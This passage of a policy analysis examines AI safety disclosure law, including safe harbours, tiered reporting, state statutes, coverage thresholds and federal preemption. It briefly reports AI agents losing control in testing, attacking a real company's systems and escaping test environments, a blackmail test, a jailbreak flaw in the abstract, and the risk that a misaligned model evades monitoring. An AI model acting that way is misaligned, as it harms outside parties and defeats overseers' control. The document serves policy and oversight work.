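The best-known safe harbour for safety reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others voluntarily send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, so people have less to fear from reporting honestly. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports through a public database and safety alerts.

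Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations forbids the FAA to use these reports in enforcement cases, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
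- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

The system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA forwards those reports without removing names, sending accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department.

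The separation between NASA and the FAA addresses a conflict that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found in its review of nine industries. A government may want reports so that it can learn from mistakes or punish those responsible, but people who expect a fine are less willing to report. Few reporting systems serve both purposes, and the paper suggests a separate system for each. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

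A similar system for AI could let engineers or companies report near misses to an office with no power to fine them. It would suit an event like the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, which apparently harmed nobody. But the aviation rules would need changes before they could apply to companies. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, so if officials treated even one as a violation, a five-year limit like the FAA's would rule out a waiver for the rest. Companies that file reports, unlike pilots, also have customers who might switch to a rival.

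A state's promise also binds only that state. California could agree not to fine a developer over a report, but it couldn't stop the FTC from investigating or another state's attorney general from suing.

### Whether immunity shelters negligence

One objection to safe harbours is that they reward carelessness. A developer might leave its agents unwatched to save money, let one break into a hospital's records, and escape a fine by reporting the intrusion promptly. Developers that expected this leniency would have less reason to take precautions.

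The aviation system limits this risk by excluding accidents and deliberate violations. An AI law could similarly deny protection to a developer that harmed outsiders, ignored an earlier warning or failed to make repairs. The Hugging Face breach would probably not qualify for protection, because the agents attacked a real company.

These exclusions remove protection from the reports that companies most fear to make. A developer that suspects its agents have damaged another company's systems would again have a reason not to investigate closely. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. As in aviation, officials couldn't use the report to punish the developer, but they could act on evidence from other sources. Victims could also still sue, using the developer's logs or records from their own systems.

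This would leave a negligent developer open to lawsuits, which answers much of the objection, but some of the legal exposure that discourages testing would remain. A duty to test and monitor is therefore necessary for the most serious dangers, which would still be damaging for a developer to report under any acceptable safe harbour.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could use developers' records to find out whether reporting laws reduce testing, by comparing tests that can produce a reportable result with similar tests that can't. The total amount of testing wouldn't be enough, because developers probably test more as their models become more capable, whatever the law requires.

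The state laws happen to allow such a comparison because they count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. A test of whether a model can carry out a large attack alone may produce a result that the developer has to summarise publicly, while a test of how much the model helps a human hacker usually won't. If the duty discourages testing, one would expect developers to have shifted staff time and computing power away from tests of unsupervised attacks since January 2026, or to have made those tests easier.

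Such a shift would be strong evidence, because AI agents are increasingly able to work alone, which gives developers a reason to move in the opposite direction. If researchers found no shift, the duty might still have prevented some tests. Internal messages could help show whether it did, especially any in which lawyers advised against a test because the company would have to report the result. The auditors that Illinois will require may be less help, because checking compliance gives them little reason to look for tests that a developer decided not to run.

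## Who should receive the information

The choice of recipients determines much of the harm a disclosure mandate does to a company, and also who can act on the danger. A developer loses customers over a safety report only if those customers learn of it. Rivals can copy a method only if they see it, and prosecutors can use a report most easily if they can read it.

### What each recipient can do with a report

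When a developer publishes a test result, hospitals and other customers can compare its model with others, journalists can press the worst company to improve, and outside researchers can look for mistakes in the test. None of them has to wait for an official to act. But publication also puts the developer at the greatest disadvantage, because rivals, lawyers and attackers can read the result too, and many other readers see only a headline, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail test. If every company publishes comparable results, none can gain customers by staying silent, but attackers learn at least as much as before.

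A government agency can investigate the result, warn water companies and keep the method secret. The developer should lose few sales by reporting confidentially. The report can still help the state sue the developer, as OpenAI's own count of lost-control incidents did in California.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the agency receiving the information must keep it secure, understand it, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to act impartially. They suggest that developers send reports on hacking to a cybersecurity agency and reports on biological weapons to a biosecurity agency, since one office is unlikely to have both kinds of expertise.

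California's Office of Emergency Services has too little authority, because SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer repair or withdraw a model. ARI also objects that the law provides for no emergency response, and wants any federal version to let experts plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe. New York's office should be better equipped. Fees on developers will fund it, and it can issue its own rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

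Unlike customers and officials, a rival can use the information to repair its own model. It can also tell the discloser's customers about the flaw or copy whatever is useful in the report, though a warning about a flaw gives it much less to copy than the design of a filter does.

### Giving each recipient a different part

The three recipients need different things, so a developer can use tiered disclosure, which means giving each one a different level of detail about the same matter.

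Kolt and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind. Under their scheme, only governments would learn how a developer trains its models and what it plans to build. Governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society would all receive test results and information about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The public would receive nothing directly. Other developers would get some damaging reports without the name of the company involved, but suitably secure government bodies would get the name.

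Only developers that contributed reports would receive them, so a company that stayed silent couldn't learn from the others. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. In the earlier two-company example, where each gained 4 by staying silent, a deposit above 4 would deter silence if the other members were sure to notice the silence.

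The proposal would suit developers by keeping embarrassing findings out of the newspapers. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the nine co-authors were employed. Kolt and the co-authors also had a good reason to propose secrecy, since many of the reports would describe dangerous abilities in detail.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported similar views from a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models, which estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a given harm. Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. One can divide information about a flaw in much the same way.

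Suppose developer A discovers that a general way of phrasing requests gets past its model's protections against hacking, and has reason to think that the models of B and C share the flaw. A tiered scheme might work as follows:

| Recipient | Time | What A sends | What A leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and other developers whose models may be affected | At once | A description precise enough to reproduce the flaw, test requests and a suggested repair | Its training methods, customer records and the full design of its filter |
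| Government agency | At once | The models likely to be affected, the dangerous help they give, any sign that attackers know of the flaw, and A's repair date | Working examples, unless the agency needs them and can store them securely |
| Public | After repair, or at a fixed deadline | The general type of flaw, the models affected, any harm, and how long each company took to repair its model | The exact phrasing and anything else that would help an attacker rebuild it |

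B and C can start testing on the first day. The agency can tell water companies to watch for intrusions without explaining the method, and can check that B and C have acted on the warning. B might otherwise ignore the warning, or claim that the flaw didn't affect its model.

The public report has to name all the affected companies together. If it named only company A, customers might move to company B, whose model had the same flaw. A joint report that credits A with the discovery prevents most of that loss. It also lets customers see that, say, A repaired its model in four days and C took two months.

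Without a deadline, C could hold up the public report by never finishing its repair. Security researchers have long faced this problem with ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives those companies 90 days to issue a fix before it publishes details. That practice doesn't fully suit AI models, because a developer can block the known phrasings and miss a variant, and a company that has released its model's weights can't repair the copies people have downloaded. For a model with released weights, the public report might have to omit the method permanently.

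The rule that only contributors receive reports would also cause trouble here. If C had never joined the scheme, withholding the warning would punish C but also leave water companies exposed to anyone who used C's model. A better rule would send urgent warnings to every affected developer and keep other benefits, such as shared collections of tests, for contributors.

Jackson and colleagues' participants wanted a trusted body outside both government and industry to run the exchange. They suggested an information sharing and analysis centre, which gathers reports of threats and passes warnings to its members. Their example of a neutral recipient was NASA's aviation reporting system, although NASA is part of the government. Like NASA, an AI centre could remove A's name before warning B and C. It could also test B's and C's models itself, so A would not have to probe a competitor's product.

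### What present laws do with reports

The American state laws separate public documents from confidential reports, but they have no separate category for information shared with competitors. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal model use from their public-records laws, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain them by request. California's exemption matters more because of a late change to SB 53. An earlier version would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, according to a California Legislature analysis, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for the state.

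The states differ in what officials may do next. The California entry comes from Counsel Stack's copy of a section of the state's business code, and the other entries come from the texts of the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other records exempt from public requests | Reports from employees who work on critical safety risks | Copies of reports that the office sends to other government bodies | Employee reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |
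| Staff who may see internal-use summaries | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorised to know | Those with a specific need to know |
| Reports that officials may pass on | The law lists incident and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The law lists incident reports |
| Content of the annual report | Anonymised, combined information about incidents | The same, with other safety information and proposed changes to the law | As in New York |

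California and Illinois don't expressly forbid their officials to pass on an internal-use summary. But each law omits these summaries from its list of reports that officials may share, which gives a cautious official a reason to withhold them. If a summary revealed that an unreleased model could break into industrial control systems, California officials might never tell the federal cybersecurity agency. New York's rule handles such a case better, but it may also burden developers more because the office must consider sending the summaries to the state's Attorney General.

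California might not even learn of some incidents, because it can accept a federal standard in place of its own even if that standard doesn't require reports to the state. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York closed this gap by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

Critics of these laws object that the lessons of an incident don't reach other developers. GovAI's recommendations after the Hugging Face breach included sharing lessons across the industry, but none of the three statutes gives an official that job. The annual reports are the only regular channel, and they are slow. An incident reported to California on January 2, 2027, the day after the first annual report is due, may not appear until 2028, and one reported to Illinois the same month may not appear until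 2029. By then the developer may have replaced the model involved.

The reports will also omit much of what an engineer would want, because they combine incidents and must exclude anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The Office of Emergency Services could satisfy the law by writing that it reviewed three incidents involving deception, and B would learn nothing from that about what to test. Vagueness helps to hide which company reported, but a prompt warning can be useful without describing the incident. An official could tell every large developer to check whether its agents can get out of a test environment by a particular route, without saying who discovered the problem.

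The Frontier Model Forum warns of a related failure, in which information never reaches the people who most need it because nobody is responsible for receiving or acting on it. Forum members can share such information with each other voluntarily, but a developer outside the Forum receives it only if someone decides to pass it on.

### Details that help attackers

Anyone who can use a report to repair a flaw can probably also use it to exploit the flaw. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals might intercept reports and that recipients might misuse them. Each additional recipient adds to the risk. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking an attack method before developers have repaired their models, and the chances are independent, the risk of a leak is about 6 percent with three recipients and about 18 percent with ten.

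That calculation favours a short list, but it leaves out attackers who find the flaw themselves. If criminals are already exploiting it, secrecy protects very little, and each unwarned developer remains vulnerable. A should therefore warn more companies, and sooner, when it sees signs of an attack.

How well recipients protect the information matters as much as how many there are. Kolt and colleagues require government bodies and outside experts to protect it well, but they select developers by whether they contribute. Their scheme would send participating developers full reports of thefts of model weights and evidence of new hacking abilities. A thief could target whichever company guards those reports worst, so it would make sense to hold developers to the same security standard as the other recipients.

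Charnock and colleagues point out that a detailed account of how a developer monitors its internal models could help outsiders, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. They propose that the developer publish a summary and give the details to regulators and trusted outside bodies. The public could then learn that a developer reviews its agents' actions and how often the review catches planted misbehaviour, but not which actions trigger an alarm.

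### News of capabilities and the risk of a race

A report can also increase danger even if it contains no technical know-how. If B learns that A is far ahead, or only just ahead, B may cut its safety work to catch up. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer revealing that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, which might make competitors feel they have to do the same.

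Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this possibility in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another.

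They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the results for two teams, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. No team can choose a safety level above 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster if *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster if *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
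|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ* / 2*e* | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | *c* / (1 + *e*) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ / *e* | 42% | 42% |

When *μ* is 2, *e* is 1 and the teams know everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to full safety. If it chose a higher level, the other team would cut its own safety to win. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 1.5, it chooses full safety, as it would have if the teams knew nothing. Knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous without making lopsided ones safer. With these numbers, three races in four are close enough for the leader to cut back on safety.

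Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that more information generally increases the danger. But developers already know how capable their own models are, so a law that reveals capabilities moves them towards the third row of the table from the second, rather than from the first. Between those two rows, the risk rises from 33 to 42 percent in one case but falls from 56 to 42 percent in the other, where the teams mind losing less and a given lead therefore allows more safety.

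The result also depends on strong assumptions: the race happens once and has one winner, safety work always slows a team down, and teams can't use what they learn to negotiate a slowdown. If losing does a team little harm, so that *e* is close to 0, the leader chooses full safety unless the race is extremely close. The market for AI models has several large sellers, and a company that releases its model second can still earn billions, so the race model probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary product launches. It is more plausible if developers believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. The internal-use information that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose is directly relevant to that belief, which is a good reason to send it to regulators and delay publication, as they suggest for the most sensitive parts.

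Sharing safeguards, by contrast, can make disaster less likely. The model doesn't include this kind of sharing, but a small change can represent it. Suppose A gives B a protective method that halves the speed each team loses for a given level of safety. When *μ* is 2, *e* is 1 and both teams know everything, the risk of disaster drops from 42 to 23 percent, because the leader can maintain twice as much safety with the same lead, up to the maximum.

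The distinction is hard to apply to some methods. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions can be both a safeguard and a capability, because an obedient model is also a more useful product. Under their own scheme, participating developers would also learn when a rival's model shows dangerous abilities, including signs of long-term planning. B may need to know that such an ability is possible to test for it, but it doesn't need to know how much computing power A used or when A plans to release the model.

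### How nuclear operators share failures in private

American nuclear operators have shared reports of their failures for more than four decades, mostly out of public view. They began after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which an earlier warning might have prevented. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led operators to reduce the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the staff noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning didn't reach them. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

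The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Plants send it reports of equipment failures and mistakes. Its staff look for those that could happen elsewhere and send every operator an account of the cause, with recommendations in the most serious cases. INPO also inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies, and checks whether the plant has acted on those recommendations. It then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

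Several kinds of pressure make operators take part. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes meetings at which its president showed the assembled chief executives one another's ratings. An executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues who knew that another accident could turn the public against all of their plants. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. If private pressure fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised lax management for years with little success. The plant closed in 1987 only when the NRC ordered it to, after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty.

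The drawback of this candour is that the public knows less. People who live near a plant can read the NRC's inspection reports but not INPO's rating. A campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could withhold commercial information that a company had given it voluntarily and would not normally publish. Neighbours of Peach Bottom therefore had no way to know how badly the industry's own inspectors thought of the plant.

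Members of an AI institute on this model would be under less pressure to improve and would compete more with one another. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so a company risked losing few customers by describing its failures to another. AI developers sell to the same hospitals and banks, don't need a licence to operate, and share no insurer that could raise their premiums after a bad rating. They do have some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's accidents, since the bills introduced after the Hugging Face breach would also bind OpenAI's competitors. But that fear alone did not make the managers of Peach Bottom change. If lawmakers let developers share information about their failures in private, they would need a regulator able to stop a company that ignored its peers. They could also require each company to publish whether it had repaired the faults reviewers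 found.

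## Which companies the rule must reach

AI developers have no shared insurer to push them into a scheme like INPO, so a disclosure law reaches only the companies its text covers. If the law doesn't cover a close rival, the companies it does cover still face part of the competitive penalty for sharing safety information.

### How one silent rival restores part of the penalty

In the earlier example, business worth *r* = 3 moved from a developer that disclosed to a rival that didn't. Reading a rival's findings was worth 2, and disclosing cost 1. Suppose a third developer, C, competes with A and B. If A alone discloses, it still loses business worth 3, but 2 of that goes to B and 1 to C. If B alone discloses, it loses 2 to A and 1 to C.

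If a mandate covers only A and B, they stop taking business from each other, but each still loses 1 to C, so a third of the penalty remains. Each also gains 2 from the other's findings and spends 1 on disclosure, so each ends at 0. C wins business worth 2 and reads two sets of findings worth 4 in total.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mandate covers A and B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
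| The mandate covers all three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A and B would each gain 3 from extending the law to C, so both have a commercial reason to campaign for wider coverage. C would lose 3 and has a reason to campaign against it.

The remaining penalty depends on the share of customers leaving A who choose C. Economists who study mergers call this the diversion ratio, and here it is one in three. If it were one in thirty, A would lose only 0.1 to C. To remove most of the penalty, a law has to cover the companies that A's customers see as alternatives, but it need not cover every company that trains a model. The gap in coverage also matters mainly for published information, not for confidential reports.

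### What the present thresholds catch and miss

According to METR, the main thresholds in the three state laws, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The laws therefore probably remove most of the competitive disadvantage of sharing safety information among the largest American sellers.

The Biden administration first used the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had reached it, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will soon burden many harmless ones.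 But the number of companies affected may be smaller than the number of models, because one developer can release several a year. Developers below the revenue threshold also have much lighter duties.

A fixed compute threshold may do more harm by missing capable models. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that training efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in February 2025 would take half as many by June 2026 and a tenth as many by mid-2029. Models with that ability would then fall below even the European threshold of 10^25.

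That drift matters less for competition than for safety. By 2029, few customers of a leading developer would accept a model that only matched the best of early 2025, so a company selling one could win little business by withholding safety information. The same model might still help someone hack a water company. A law meant to remove the competitive penalty for disclosure has to keep covering the most advanced developers, while one meant to warn the public must also cover abilities that remain dangerous after they become cheap to develop.

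Developers can also stay under the threshold while competing with the newest models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, and the smaller model reproduces much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

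The revenue test has a different gap, because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until January 2028. AI companies grow this fast. Anthropic's revenue and usage roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026. A new rival could therefore win a lot of business before it had to summarise its risk assessments.

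### Size, computing power or measured ability

Computing power is a practical basis for deciding which developers the law covers, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Duties can therefore start early, and nobody has to test the model first to find out whether the law applies.

Some critics would base coverage on the company instead. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. Size is a good guide to the competitive penalty, because a company can't win much paid business without earning revenue, but it is a poorer guide to danger, since a small laboratory could build a model that helps with cyberattacks. According to the Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill would cover any company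 that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. This spending test could cover a well-funded newcomer before it had any sales.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, define frontier models by the abilities that create the relevant risks, and update the definition regularly. This is the most direct way to decide which models to cover, but someone has to test them. If coverage depended on a developer's own results, the developer could escape the law by testing less thoroughly, just as it can avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it. Government testers would have less reason to do this, but they would first have to know about the model and gain access to it.

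The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The AI Office can also add a model below that threshold, and the European Commission can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The American states have no comparable power to add a distilled model that competes with the leading models. ARI argues that any federal law should let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers.

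The European design is the best of these, because a numerical threshold settles most cases quickly and officials can correct the rest. Its weakness is that companies will lobby for exemptions. A developer that won one while its close rivals stayed covered would be in C's position.

### Developers based elsewhere

A law can apply to a company because of where the company is based or where it sells. The European rule applies to any model above the threshold that is or will be available in the EU, wherever its developer is based. California's law isn't expressly limited to Californian companies, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, and New York's covers models with a link to the state. On paper, then, a Chinese developer whose model is large enough and has customers in California must file the same reports as OpenAI.

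California would struggle to enforce that duty. Its Attorney General could win a judgment against a company with no offices or bank accounts in the United States and never collect it. The state would also find it hard to question the company's staff or examine its test records. The company would therefore be less likely to be caught than an American developer, and its effective fine would be lower. The EU has a stronger enforcement power, since Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

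Even perfect enforcement in California would leave a gap elsewhere. A hospital in Brazil can read the transparency report that OpenAI publishes under Californian law, but none of these laws requires a Chinese developer to publish anything if it sells in Brazil and not in California or Europe. OpenAI could then lose Brazilian customers because it complied with Californian law. The European Code causes less of this harm because most reports under it go to the AI Office rather than the public.

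Differences among the rules in the three American states create much less of an advantage. The large developers sell nationwide, so each must meet New York's 72-hour deadline and, from 2028, commission the audit that Illinois requires. A company could avoid the audit by leaving Illinois, but it would lose its customers there.

### Chinese developers and open models

Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. This makes the developers closer rivals in one respect, because a bank that would never send its records to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers or rent it from an American cloud company. The state laws apply to whoever trained the model, so hosting it doesn't by itself make the cloud company a frontier developer.

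American export controls may also push Chinese developers below the disclosure threshold. The controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent such chips in overseas data centres. A company short of chips has a strong reason to train efficiently or to distil a rival's model, and either method can keep it under 10^26 operations. A disclosure law based on computing power is therefore more likely to miss Chinese developers as export controls become more effective.

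There is some evidence that Chinese companies compete closely enough with American laboratories to matter for the rule. If US officials are roughly right that Chinese imitations cost American laboratories billions of dollars a year, many customers already treat the imitations as substitutes. But the officials were arguing against copying, so they had a reason to choose a high figure. Customers who switch to save money also may not care about safety reports.

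A technical lag matters more to customers who adopt new models quickly. Suppose the best open model is six months behind. A software company that upgrades within weeks of each release would notice the difference and might stay with an American developer despite a bad report. A hospital that changes its model once a year often uses one that is at least six months old anyway, so it would give up little by switching. Government agencies and defence contractors are likely to reject a Chinese model however good it is. Chinese developers therefore probably gain least from staying silent when selling to governments, and most when selling to price-conscious businesses that don't need the newest model.

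Lawmakers could narrow the gap by placing duties on the American companies that sell access to foreign models. For instance, if a developer has published no test results for a highly capable model, lawmakers could require any cloud company that hosts it to publish its own. This would cost cloud companies money and wouldn't cover customers who download the weights privately, but it would apply to businesses that a state court can fine.

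### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main steps:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
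- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides a conflicting state law such as Colorado's.

The March framework also said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replies that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. Only a federal statute could clearly do that, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

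The administration has used pressure successfully against state AI laws where legal means have not worked. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced a broader AI law after the Justice Department joined a case against it. The state had agreed to pause enforcement, and the court then blocked enforcement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado changed the law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, so the case leaves the administration's legal theory largely untested.

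### The bills in Congress and the White House accord

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). After consulting developers and other experts, the Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers, so it could add a distilled model without waiting for Congress. Because the bill covers capabilities as well as incidents, it might also require the developer in the earlier example to report its finding about the water company.

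The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, goes further. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but only from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would therefore miss the same efficient and distilled models that the state laws miss. It would also bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

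A federal law could strengthen enforcement through daily fines. An earlier draft from June proposed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In the earlier calculation, a company of Anthropic's size would do better by publishing a bad result only if the fine for omitting it exceeded $52 million. The maximum daily fine would pass that level in 53 days if courts treated the omission as a continuing violation. But the draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

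Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her November 19 outline would let states keep laws with stronger protections than the federal one, an arrangement called floor preemption. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may proceed without him. Trump could still veto the bill.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for such rules on September 9. OpenAI had already supported the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Both positions fit the three-company example, in which A gains when the law reaches C. But a single federal law could also be cheaper to follow, or weaker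 than what the states might pass next, so OpenAI's support doesn't show which advantage it expects.

The administration has preferred voluntary measures, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*. When companies signed the White House accord, the Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each one. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty, so a signatory that withholds safety information risks embarrassment but can still profit from its silence. A large enough fine would remove that profit. The accord also places no obligations on rivals that did not sign, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers.

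### One national rule or state rules first

One argument for a single national rule is that a state can't regulate how a company trains a model without affecting other states. The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that training a separate frontier model for each state would be prohibitively expensive, so if California required a change, the product would change everywhere. This is a strong objection to separate state rules on how to build a model, but a much weaker one to disclosure laws, because a developer can train one model and write a report that meets the strictest state's requirements.

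The better argument for a national disclosure rule is that it would reach more companies. A company can leave Illinois more easily than it can leave the United States. If a foreign developer refused to report, the federal government could block it from the whole American market. It could also require cloud companies in every state to test the models they host, and it has more experts on cyberattacks and weapons than any state office. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, adds that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about faster AI adoption and covers state AI laws of every kind.

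Supporters of state rules can answer that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a coherent regime with shared definitions. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, endorses mandated transparency as the right starting point. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

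A federal law that cancelled the state duties without replacing them would be the worst outcome for the competitive penalty. Every developer could then stop disclosing, and any that continued to publish would risk the full loss of 3. A federal floor would avoid this by holding every company in the American market to the same minimum. A stricter state rule would still apply to all the large developers that sell in that state.

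A federal floor would create its own disputes, because courts would have to decide which law protects people more. For example, New York requires a report within 72 hours but generally only after harm has occurred, while a federal law might allow seven days but include near misses. Congress could reduce these disputes by letting states add to each federal duty separately, so that New York could keep its shorter deadline and apply it to the wider federal list of incidents.

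### How to tell whether an uncovered rival gains from silence

Researchers would need to compare where A's customers go after A publishes a bad test result with where they go when they leave for other reasons. Growth in C's sales wouldn't be enough to answer the question.

Suppose that when A raises its price, a third of the customers who leave choose C, which the law doesn't cover. A then reports that its model can help with cyberattacks, B has to report a similar result, and C says nothing. If half of the customers who leave A after the report choose C, the increase would be good evidence that C gained from its silence. If the share stays at a third, customers probably left because of what they learned about A, not because C said nothing.

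Some services let software developers switch between many companies' models with a small change to their code, and researchers could see such movements in the services' records within days. These developers can switch more easily than hospitals and banks, so the result might overstate how readily those institutions would switch. Researchers would also have to exclude weeks in which C cut its price or released a new model. The strongest evidence would be a fall in C's share of A's departing customers back to about a third after the law was extended to C and C reported a similar danger.

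## What happened when other industries were made to disclose

Nobody has yet made that comparison for AI developers, whose disclosure duties in the United States began only in January 2026. Mine owners, hospitals, drug companies and carmakers have had similar duties for longer. Their experience gives some evidence on whether companies comply, whether people become safer, and whether disclosure causes the commercial harm that companies fear.

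### Mine owners and the prominence of safety records

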